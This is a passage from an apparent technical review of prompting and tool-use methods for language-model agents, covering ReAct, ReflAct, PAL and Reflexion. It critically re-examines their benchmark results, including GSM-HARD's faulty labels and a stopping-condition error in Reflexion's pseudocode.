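In the synonym test, the researchers seem to have substituted words automatically, even inside other words. Replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" turned "open" into "oballpointpen", so the exemplar printed in the appendix shows the agent entering the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". Similarly, "potato" became "saucepanato". A model that copied the command could not have opened anything. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of synonyms, especially as GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus changed by less than seven points.

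Similarity between exemplars and tasks can explain why a prompted agent succeeds at all, but not why it does better with thoughts than without them, because the actions-only prompt uses the same exemplars. Performance also depends on this similarity when the thoughts aren't interleaved. With the thoughts gathered at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars came from another task.

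### ReflAct and newer prompted models

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, cite the 2024 study as evidence against ReAct, but their own experiments are kinder to it. They ran four models on 134 ALFWorld games without thoughts, with ReAct, and with a single plan at the start. They also tested ReflAct, their own prompt, which asks the model to compare its current state with the goal before each action. The success rates, in percent, were:

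| Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

ReAct beat the prompt without thoughts on all four models. Only the larger Llama's gain is clearly outside the margin of error, but the four gains together are unlikely to be due to chance. A single plan did at least as well as ReAct, which supports the earlier finding that ALFWorld doesn't require thoughts in the middle of the game.

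This doesn't hold in every environment. On ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments in a text game, the smaller Llama succeeded in 14.2% of tasks without thoughts, 14.7% with a plan at the start and 27.5% with ReAct. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble remembering and following an initial plan. For the other three models, the success rates with a plan and with ReAct were within two percentage points of each other.

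They also measured what a thought does to the next action. For each step, they calculated the entropy of the model's action probabilities,

*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *c*) log π(*a* | *c*)

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a* in context *c*. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many actions and zero when one action is certain. Without thoughts, the smaller Llama's average was 1.23. With ReAct, it was 0.30. If the logarithm is the natural one, this is like going from a choice among 3.4 equally likely actions to a choice among 1.3.

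Lower entropy helps only if the thought is right. In a game about heating an apple, the researchers stopped the agent in front of an open microwave and gave it different thoughts. A relevant thought concentrated probability on suitable actions, while incorrect ones shifted it to unsuitable actions. In full games, ReAct solved some tasks that the agent without thoughts failed, but it failed others that the agent without thoughts solved, even with GPT-4o. One ReAct agent looking for a bar of soap planned to return to a cabinet it had already searched.

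ReflAct is meant to prevent this by changing the content of the thoughts. In a ReAct exemplar, the agent's thought is that it has found a spray bottle and needs to take it. In the ReflAct exemplar, the thought covers where the agent is, what it has found and how this brings it closer to the goal. With ReflAct, the smaller Llama's success rate rose from 29.1% to 60.5%. It was only 29.9% when the thoughts stated the situation and the goal without relating them. These results are evidence against the claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters, although the larger Llama gained only 2.3 points from ReflAct.

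Some of ReflAct's gain over ReAct may come from how often the agent writes thoughts rather than from their content. In the printed exemplars, the ReAct agent writes three thoughts for six actions, while the ReflAct agent writes one before every action. A fair test would have both agents write the same number of thoughts.

Kim and colleagues print only one exemplar for ALFWorld, in which an agent puts a spray bottle on a toilet. GPT-4o still completed 85.1% of games with ReAct, so it must have heated, cooled and cleaned objects without seeing an exemplar of those tasks. The setup came from another group's code, and its instructions may have listed the commands. Either way, a capable model doesn't always need two exemplars of exactly the right type.

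### Models trained to think between tool calls

All of these experiments used prompts to make a model alternate thoughts and actions, but many newer models learn to do so in training. *DeepTool* (2026) describes a model that learned to think between tool calls through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes models that MiniMax trained on long agent trajectories for tasks that take hundreds of alternating reasoning and action steps.

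The finding about mismatched exemplars applies only to exemplar prompting, and a trained agent usually has no exemplars to match. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give their agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a system prompt, tool definitions and the task. The tool definitions list the commands it can use, information the 2024 prompts lacked. Such an agent's performance could still depend on how closely a task resembles its training data, but swapping exemplars can't test that.

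Researchers have tested whether trained models do better with thoughts than without, but they can't always remove the thoughts completely. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) notes that users can't turn off Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. Even at the low setting, the model wrote about 198 tokens of reasoning per step, so it can't provide a true actions-only baseline.

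Where a comparison is possible, more thinking doesn't always help. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use tools to judge other agents' work. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking turned on. GPT-5-mini generally did better at medium effort than at low, but high effort brought no consistent further gain. Overthinking, where extra reasoning makes results worse, therefore affects trained models as well as prompted ones.

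The effect also depends on what the agent has to work out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to models from three families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Thinking before answering helped the models judge whether an action was possible and what state it would lead to, but did little to help them judge whether a goal could be reached. These were written questions and not games, but an ALFWorld agent needs the same kind of judgement about actions when it has to go to the sink before it can clean a knife.

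Writing thoughts improved an agent's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, by a fairly small amount. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the agent's tool for writing thoughts lowered its score from 57.5% to 51.75%. A chain of thought without the agent scored 30%. Most of the agent's advantage therefore came from its other parts, such as dividing the work among specialised roles and running code to check answers.

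### Does an agent need its old thoughts?

Most of the work on timing in trained agents addresses a slightly different question from the 2024 study. The agent writes a new thought at each step, and the experiments vary whether its earlier thoughts stay in the context. They don't test whether one plan at the start would be enough, or whether a placebo would do as well, so the evidence for those two findings still comes from prompted models.

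Keeping old thoughts often helps when an agent uses tools. It improved results on all seven benchmarks in *DeepTool*. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), it raised the scores of Qwen3 models by roughly 2 to 5% on multi-turn tool-calling tasks.

Keeping earlier reasoning seems to have a different effect in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of goal-directed dialogue, such as persuading someone to donate money. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning lowered the average result in three of them and raised it slightly in the fourth. DeepSeek V4 Flash already retains its earlier reasoning only when it is calling tools.

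But Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this same model could do slightly better at tool-based work with much of its old reasoning removed. After each step, their method deleted up to 80% of the paragraphs in the agent's latest thought, starting with those most predictable to a second model. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, this raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.718. Removing more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower the reward.

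Their explanation is that an old thought matters while it is the only record of a conclusion. Once the agent has written the conclusion into a file or a program, or received it back as an observation, the thought is mostly redundant. The researchers found signs that the agent later had to repeat its reasoning or replan in 67.3% of cases where a conclusion existed only in the thoughts, compared with 36.2% of cases where it was also stored elsewhere. In controlled tests, deleting the latest thought lowered the agent's score, but clearing the thoughts after the agent had saved the relevant code did not.

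This may also explain why a single plan works so well on ALFWorld. The observations already record where the agent has been, what it found there and what it picked up. Thoughts in the middle of the game mostly repeat this information, and when they get it wrong, as with the pencil and the empty shelf, the agent would have done better without them.

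## PAL: writing a program and letting an interpreter compute the answer

ReAct can bring outside facts into a chain of thought, but the model still does the arithmetic. PAL leaves that to a Python interpreter.

### Exemplars without answers

A chain-of-thought exemplar consists of a question *x*, the reasoning *t* and the answer *y*. Gao and colleagues leave out the answer, so a PAL exemplar is the pair (*x*, *t*). The reasoning is a series of statements, each in English or Python. The English goes in comments, which the interpreter ignores.

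Given a few of these pairs and a new question, the frozen model writes a program in the same style. The interpreter runs the program once, and the output is the answer. None of the exemplars includes a result, so the model has no example to follow for working one out itself.

When a benchmark already had a chain-of-thought prompt, Gao and colleagues kept its questions and rewrote only the solutions, so PAL's gains don't come from better-chosen example questions. The mathematics prompt has eight examples. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the program calculates *money_spent* and then *money_left*. Comments did not improve the mathematics results, so these examples rely on descriptive variable names.

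### The bakery problem

The paper's opening example is about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves does the bakery have left? With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that 93 + 39 = 132 and then that 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. A correct program would be:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold_morning = 93
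loaves_sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = (loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning
          - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned)
print(answer)
```

This prints 74, which is correct. In the chain of thought, the model subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. An interpreter can't correct that mistake, because the arithmetic was right: 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. If PAL does better on this problem, it is because writing a program led the model to set the problem up differently.

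Two other examples in the paper show more clearly what the interpreter adds. In one, Jane was born on the last day of February 2001, today is her 16th birthday, and the task is to find the date in 24 hours. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that February ends on the 28th but still answered 29 February 2017, a date that doesn't exist. PAL's program used a date library, which gives 1 March.

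The other question describes a table of penguins, deletes one called Bernard, and asks how many of the rest are under eight years old. The chain of thought counted Bernard anyway. The program removed him from a list before counting, so the interpreter kept track of the change.

### Results with Codex

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a version of Codex, with greedy decoding. These are some of the results, in percent:

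| Task | Chain-of-thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-HARD (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Colours and positions of objects | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Penguins in a table | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Dates | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 73.0 | 96.7 |
| Repeating words as instructed | 68.8 | 90.6 |

The 15-point lead on GSM8K reported in the paper's abstract is over PaLM-540B, which scored 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. PAL used Codex, which scored 65.6% with the same kind of prompt. PAL's gain on the same model is therefore 6.4 points, so more than half of the 15 points came from using a different model.

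Better arithmetic explains only part of those 6.4 points, since adding a calculator to chain-of-thought raised Codex's score by 2.3 points. Most of the other four points probably came from how the model set up the problems. Gao and colleagues found a possible reason when they compared chains and programs for 20 questions about rows of objects. The chains called the rightmost object "the fifth item" or "the third item", for example, depending on the length of the row. The programs consistently used *objects[-1]*, Python's expression for the last item in a list.

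Voting over 40 samples per question also reduced PAL's lead on GSM8K to 2.4 points, with chain-of-thought at 78.0% and PAL at 80.4%. This makes sense if many of the errors PAL prevents are random slips, which voting also corrects. A vote over 40 chains beat a single PAL program, although it takes 40 times as many samples.

PAL's gains were larger on tasks that require tracking many items. As questions listed more objects, chain-of-thought became less accurate, while PAL stayed close to 100%. The counting task has 1,000 questions, so its 23.7-point gain is reliable. The word-repetition task has only 32, and PAL answered seven more of them correctly than chain-of-thought did. Chain-of-thought is also a weak baseline for that task, because Codex scored higher, at 81.3%, when asked for the answer with no reasoning.

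Shortly after PAL appeared, Wenhu Chen and three co-authors released Program of Thoughts, which also has a model write its reasoning as a program and an interpreter run it. Gao and colleagues say that the two methods are conceptually similar, but that Program of Thoughts covered only mathematical problems and used exemplars chosen for each benchmark. If so, better exemplars could explain part of its gains, and PAL's experiments are the cleaner test of switching from text to code.

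### Which parts of PAL matter

To test whether the interpreter was necessary, Gao and colleagues added the answer to the end of each example program in the prompt, so the model had to write a program and state its result without running it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, slightly above the 19.7% for answering with no reasoning.

Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL's main benefit comes from combining the model with the interpreter. But the test behind this conclusion was hard for the model, which had to go straight from a finished program to a final number without writing down any intermediate values. Chain-of-thought prompting, which includes those values, scored 65.6%. The experiment shows that Codex could not execute a whole program in one step, but not how well it would have done by tracing the program line by line.

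A second test kept the interpreter but reduced each exemplar program to a single expression, such as 5 + 2 + 2, and accuracy fell to 47.8%. Python evaluates a single expression as reliably as a longer program, so the loss must have come from how the model set up the problem. Writing the steps separately seems to help, as it does in a chain of thought.

Variable names matter for a similar reason. When single letters replaced the descriptive names, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain-of-thought in the same comparison. Adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. The interpreter treats *a* and *money_initial* the same way, but a descriptive name keeps a number's meaning in the context while the model writes the next line.

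PAL also needs a model that can write code. Gao and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI's text models on GSM8K:

| Accuracy (%) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 26.5 | 46.9 | 65.3 |
| PAL | 8.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

The first model did much worse with PAL than with chain of thought. The second gained 18.9 points from PAL, and the third gained only 4.5 because it was much better than the second at chain-of-thought reasoning. Gao and colleagues also mention that PaLM's developers had tried generating Python for GSM8K, and that this did worse than ordinary chain of thought.

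### GSM-HARD and its labels

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the benchmark is not a demanding test of arithmetic. To make it harder, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. PAL's score fell by about 11 points and chain-of-thought's by more than 40. (The results table gives 61.2% and 23.1%, while the text of the paper gives 61.5% and 20.1%. The gap is around 40 points either way.)

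Gao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought did so badly mainly because of arithmetic. They compared the model's reasoning on 25 questions before and after the numbers were changed, and judged it nearly identical in 16 cases. They also tested whether the small numbers in the exemplars were to blame, but using exemplars with large numbers raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

That count looks slightly too high. In a question about contact lenses, the model ignored a 10% discount in the original version and applied it in the altered one, yet the paper lists the two chains as identical. Still, large numbers clearly caused many calculation errors.

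The answer key is a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues used PAL to produce most of the new answers for the 1,319 altered questions. When a PAL program had answered the original question correctly, they put the new number into the program and stored its output as the new answer. For the questions PAL had got wrong, they sampled more programs to find a correct one, and they answered the last 50 by hand.

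A program can reach the right answer to the original question by luck. Suppose a question says that 2 boxes hold 2 pens each, and the program adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying. It still prints 4. When the number of boxes changes to 5,000, the program prints 5,002, which is then recorded as the correct answer. PAL would get credit for repeating the mistake, while a model that multiplied would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found no such errors. But if 10% of the programs were faulty, a random sample of 25 would contain none about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵).

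About 71% of the labels came from programs that Codex had written for the original questions on its first attempt. If it had written equivalent programs for the altered versions, PAL would have scored at least 71%. It scored 61.2%, so the large numbers seem to have affected how Codex set up some of the problems, as well as chain-of-thought's arithmetic.

Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. The chain of thought ended in −55,828,829, though the same reasoning with correct arithmetic gives −46,593,607. *MARIO* (2024), a study of a mathematical model that combines text and code, criticises GSM-HARD for negative ages and fractional numbers of people. Its own model lost marks because it sometimes refused to give an impossible answer or rounded it to a sensible one. *MARIO* also reports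 that the written solutions still contain the original numbers, and recommends that researchers stop using GSM-HARD until someone fixes these errors.

### Programs that run and are wrong

The interpreter checks that it can run the program. It doesn't check that the program describes the question. If we change one sign in the bakery program, the last calculation becomes:

```python
answer = (loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning
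          - loaves_sold_afternoon - loaves_returned)
```

The program now prints 62, and PAL returns 62 as its answer. Python raises no error, since every variable exists and the arithmetic is correct. The name *loaves_returned* suggests that the loaves came back, but the interpreter does not use the meaning of variable names. A check that the answer is a whole number between 0 and 206 would also accept 62.

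This is a formulation error, in which the program correctly calculates something other than what the question asked for. Such errors can also occur in tasks that look purely mechanical. To count the vegetables in a list, PAL's program puts each vegetable and its quantity into a dictionary and adds up the quantities. The model selects the entries, so if it leaves out the cabbage, the total will be wrong even though the addition is right.

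A program that crashes, for example by dividing by zero or using an undefined variable, is easier to deal with because the user can see that it failed. PAL as published has no step for repairing such a program, so the model gives no answer. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), which studies models that can revise their code after running it, reports that flawed code that runs can make results worse, but code that fails to run can still lead to a correct solution because the failure forces the model to reconsider.

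Programs can also run forever. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024), a model had to plan how robots would lift boxes, and the program it wrote went into an infinite loop. The researchers stopped any program still running after 30 seconds and counted it as a failure. The model produced a partly correct plan for the same problem when it reasoned in text.

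### When text works better than code

That study compared text and code on 14 tasks, all of which a suitable program could solve. GPT-4o's average score was almost the same with both, at 79.9 for text and 80.3 for code. (The averages count each score relative to the best method on that task.) But the results for individual tasks were very different. The same research group later extended the comparison to 37 tasks in *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025). These are some of the success rates, in percent, with GPT-4o reasoning step by step before answering in text or code, and o1, a model trained to reason at length, answering in text:

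| Task | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, code | o1, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiplying numbers | 8 | 100 | 43 |
| GSM-HARD | 80 | 83 | 79 |
| Geometry | 73 | 74 | 94 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 83 | 100 |
| Dates | 88 | 72 | 87 |
| Moving boxes with robots | 30 | 1 | 45 |

Each task had 100 questions, so GPT-4o's differences on GSM-HARD, geometry and logical deduction are small enough to be due to chance. Its differences on the other four tasks are too large for that. Code is much better for Sudoku and multiplication, where a short program can carry out an exact procedure. Text is better for planning with robots, where a program has to handle constraints, search and simulation without a mistake.

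PAL's 38-point lead on GSM-HARD has nearly disappeared. GPT-4o still multiplies badly in text when both numbers are long, but each GSM-HARD question has only one altered number, and the others are usually small. Faulty questions in the benchmark may also limit how high any method can score.

PAL's advantage on date problems has reversed. Codex scored 11.4 points higher with PAL than with chain-of-thought, but GPT-4o scored 16 points lower with code than with text. It scored 24 points lower in the 2024 study, where the code prompt did not ask for reasoning first. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues suggest that code restricts how the model can reason. But their prompts merely asked for code, while PAL's examples showed how to use a date library, which may explain part of the reversal.

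A model can also write code without using the computer for what it does well, such as searching through many possibilities. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. GPT-4o solved 23% of these puzzles in text and only 5% when told to use code. With the standard system prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it solved 88%. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues give an example with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12. GPT-4o-mini guessed a formula, used Python to evaluate it, and guessed again. One guess was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25; multiplying by 1 instead of adding it would have given 24. GPT-3.5, by contrast, wrote a program that searched through the possible formulas.

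Models don't always use code when they need it. Given the choice, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too hard for it to multiply in text but not large enough to make it switch to code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right.

CodeSteer is meant to fix this. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters directs GPT-4o to use text or code, reviews the result and can prompt another attempt. This raised GPT-4o's average score over the 37 tasks from 53.3 to 86.4, ahead of o1's 82.7. However, the small model had trained on 28 of the task types, and on the other nine the lead over o1 was only 1.9 points. Chen, Hao and colleagues also chose computational tasks that are difficult for GPT-4o, so the averages probably exaggerate how much code would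 help with everyday questions.

### Why an interpreter extends what a model can do

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that an interpreter lets a model solve problems that it could not realistically solve in text. Tool-integrated reasoning is reasoning in which a model can call a tool such as an interpreter. Lin and Xu compare two versions of the same model and count a solution *y* to a problem *x* as within reach if the model produces it with at least a small probability ε.

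Suppose the answer is the output of a function *H* that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input. The model with the tool can call *H* and copy the result. The model without it has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly is 2⁻ᵐ. So the probabilities of producing a correct solution *y** are related by

*p*(text only) = *p*(with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With *m* = 20, the text-only probability is about a million times smaller. We can choose an ε between the two probabilities, so that *y** is within reach only with the tool. Anything the text-only model can solve stays within reach, because a model with a tool can also answer without it.

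This example is artificial, since no amount of reasoning would reveal the output of a random function. Lin and Xu's second argument is closer to PAL. A loop that checks every number from 1 to *N* takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether *N* is ten or ten million. In text, the model has to write out each check, so the number of tokens grows with *N*. Whatever the limit on context length, the text version will exceed it when *N* is large enough, while the program will still fit.

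Both arguments are about what a model could do, and they don't guarantee that it will write the right program or ignore the tool when text would work better.

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use an interpreter and tested it on 512 difficult competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

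The interpreter seemed to help even with problems that don't look suited to code. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem depended on a standard algorithm. On the most abstract problems, the model still scored about 9 points higher with the interpreter than without it. Sometimes it used code to test a conjecture on a few cases before trying to prove it. However, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* found very little improvement on geometry problems.

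### Does the gain survive in current models?

Recent models rarely use code the way PAL did. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how work progressed from prompting models to write programs to training them, through reinforcement learning, to reason with an interpreter. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a model can run code partway through its reasoning, read the output or error message, and reuse its variables later. Experiments on current models therefore test the value of an interpreter rather than that of PAL's single run.

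That value can still be large. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models combinatorial problems, such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The models answered either in text or with up to eight rounds of Python, including general-purpose solvers. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9% with Python. The score of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, rose from 18.5% to 70.5%.

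The paper reports a mean gain of 28 points, but that figure matches the average for only six of the 12 models. The scores in its tables give a mean gain of about 20 points across all 12. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained less than two points on the harder set, and GPT-OSS-120B lost three.

On the easier set, most of the gains were much smaller. GPT-5.5 went from 87.6% to 91.7%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. Having the tool evidently made DeepSeek-V4-Pro worse, even though a model can in theory ignore it. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, took a long and unsuccessful route through a competition problem when it had access to Python. The same study shows Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python only to confirm reasoning it had already done, in which case the tool adds little.

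The number of rounds also matters. PAL would have only one round of Python, and Pati and colleagues found that allowing four rounds instead of eight could lower a model's accuracy by as much as 37 points.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a task that can be made to require more computation without becoming conceptually harder. A hidden rule combines many terms, each depending on three yes-or-no inputs. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and must identify the next term. It first has to cancel out the effect of every earlier term on each example. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

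With 15 earlier terms and no tools, the frontier model Sol 5.6 answered all 10 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 6. With 255 earlier terms, they answered 1 and 0 out of 100 correctly. When they could run code, Sol 5.6 answered 44 of 46 correctly (server errors prevented it from completing another four) and Opus 4.8 answered 49 of 50. These models could plainly work out what to do, but they couldn't reliably carry out such a long calculation without an interpreter.

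PAL's test of a model without an interpreter gave Codex no chance to work through its program. Koplow and colleagues improved on this test by giving two smaller Qwen models that chance. They let the models solve one step with code, then turned off code execution and gave them the next step. The models still had the successful program and its output in context, and could reason before answering and revise their answer three times. Without running the program, their accuracy was below 1%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

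So an interpreter now helps less on the kind of problem that PAL started with, but it still helps a lot when a problem requires a long, exact computation. Koplow and colleagues built their task around such a computation, so the size of the effect they found is weak evidence of how often real problems need one.

### Correct answers with weaker reasoning

Access to an interpreter can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less complete. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. With an interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, with GPT-5 rising from 67.5% to 71.9% and o4-mini from 45.1% to 64.4%.

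The researchers then looked at how the models had reached their correct answers. One problem was to find the minimum of an expression. The model derived it step by step without the tool, but with the tool it tried many values and reported the smallest result. The answer was right, but testing many values doesn't prove that no smaller result exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model limits its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

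GPT-5, as judge, found fewer arithmetic errors in the solutions written with an interpreter, but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions. PAL has much the same trade-off, because the interpreter does the calculations correctly but can't check whether they are the right ones for the problem. In pairwise comparisons, the judge preferred solutions written without the interpreter, though only by 52.4% to 47.6% on average. For Claude Opus 4, it preferred those written with the interpreter.

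Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions by hand and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Their other measures had marked these solutions as the most suspicious, so the rate among all correct solutions is probably lower. The reasoning tended to be worse when a model had called the tool more often. Harder problems could explain part of that, because they may lead to both more calls and weaker reasoning.

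Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code only as a hint lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored with no interpreter. The judge still preferred the new solutions to the original ones written with the interpreter in 52.7% of comparisons. Fine-tuning the model on examples of better tool use raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

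## Reflexion: writing a lesson after each failed attempt

PAL and ReAct each attempt a task once. Reflexion adds more attempts after a failure. In the notes to their first public code, Shinn, Labash and Gopinath call it "a simple retry technique" that can enhance ReAct and other approaches.

### The loop

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator, a reflection model and a memory. The actor is a frozen model that attempts the task, for example as a ReAct agent or by writing a program. After a failure, the reflection model writes a lesson based on the trajectory, the evaluator's verdict and the existing memory. The same language model can serve as both actor and reflection model, with different prompts. For ALFWorld and HotpotQA, the reflection prompt had two exemplars, each with a failed trajectory and a good reflection on it.

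If τₜ is the trajectory of trial *t*, *r*ₜ is the verdict and *mem* is the memory, the new reflection is

*reflection*ₜ = *M*(τₜ, *r*ₜ, *mem*)

where *M* is the reflection model. In these two environments the verdict is only a pass or a fail. Shinn and colleagues discarded any richer score so that the method would work on tasks that don't provide one. The full procedure is:

1. The actor attempts the task, reading any reflections in the memory.
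2. The evaluator judges the attempt. If it passes, the run ends.
3. If it fails, the reflection model writes a reflection and adds it to the memory.
4. The environment resets and the actor tries again, unless it has used up its trials.

The stopping condition in the paper's pseudocode is wrong. The loop continues while the attempt has not passed *or* the number of trials is below the maximum. Taken literally, with a maximum of 12, an agent that succeeded on its first trial would continue to the twelfth, and an agent that never succeeded would never stop. The "or" should be "and", so that the loop stops once an attempt passes or the trials run out. The first version of the paper describes the condition correctly.

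The memory holds at most three reflections, or one in the programming experiments, because the context length is limited. Once the memory is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest. With a three-reflection memory, an agent on its twelfth trial reads only the reflections it wrote after trials 9, 10 and 11, so anything it learned on the first trial is lost unless one of those reflections repeats it. In the programming experiments, the actor also reads its previous program and the test results.

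### The mug and the desk lamp

In the paper's main example, an ALFWorld agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, which meant picking up the mug and switching on the lamp. The agent planned to find a mug first and then a lamp. After searching the drawers, it went to desk 1, saw a mug and a lamp, and took the mug.

In its next thought, it listed places where a lamp might be, although it had just seen one. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and the game printed "Nothing happens." It then walked to desk 2, which held another mug, an alarm clock, a bowl and two pencils, and wrote that it had found a desk lamp. It tried twice to use this lamp, and nothing happened either time.

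In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there next time. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task in three actions.

The advice about the order was wrong, and the agent ignored it. Its thoughts on the second trial repeat the original plan, and it took the mug first again. The reflection leaves out the actual mistakes, which were walking away from the lamp and then imagining one on desk 2. The note that the lamp was on desk 1 helped because a reset puts every object back in the same place, so a fact from one trial is still true in the next.

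Shinn and colleagues report that a ReAct agent without reflections needed six trials to solve this game. So the reflection probably saved some attempts, even though its diagnosis was wrong.

### What "verbal reinforcement" means

The published paper describes Reflexion as "verbal reinforcement learning", and in its abstract Shinn and colleagues explain that it reinforces agents through language and leaves the weights alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a number and the training procedure uses it to change the weights. A typical update is

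θ ← θ + α · *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *c*)

where θ stands for the weights, α is a small step size, and *A* measures how much better the outcome was than expected after the agent took action *a* in context *c*. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of *a*. If *A* is positive, the update makes *a* more likely. If *A* is negative, it makes *a* less likely.

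Reflexion has no such calculation. Shinn and colleagues treat the model and its memory together as the policy, and only the memory changes. Whether a new reflection makes a bad action less likely depends on how the model responds to the text, so the next attempt isn't guaranteed to be better. They also warn that an agent can get stuck in a local minimum, a poor strategy that no small change improves. The lessons don't carry over to other tasks either. An agent that has learned where the lamp is in one game starts the next with an empty memory, whereas a change to the weights affects everything the model does.

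The method has practical advantages. It can work after a handful of attempts, it doesn't need access to the model's weights, and people can read the reflections. Shinn and colleagues suggest monitoring the reflections to check an agent's intentions before it uses a tool, though this would work only if they were accurate.

Reinforcement learning can achieve much more than Reflexion when there are enough tasks to train on. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares prompting with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. In ALFWorld, the model succeeded in 31.2% of games with ReAct and 42.7% with Reflexion. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 75.5% to 90.8%, depending on the algorithm. The trained models had practised extensively on ALFWorld and the prompted ones had not, so the comparison shows the value of practice more than any flaw in reflections.

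A model can also be trained to write better reflections. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a model up to three attempts at each task, with a reflection after each failure, and rewarded each reflection according to how the next attempt went. An attempt also earned credit for later successes, at 0.6 of their value for the next attempt and 0.36 for the one after, so a failed attempt could still earn reward if it uncovered something useful. With Qwen3-4B, this beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 points on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop. Unlike Reflexion, this method makes helpful reflections more common by rewarding them during training. Training changes the model's weights, which are then frozen when the agent is in use.

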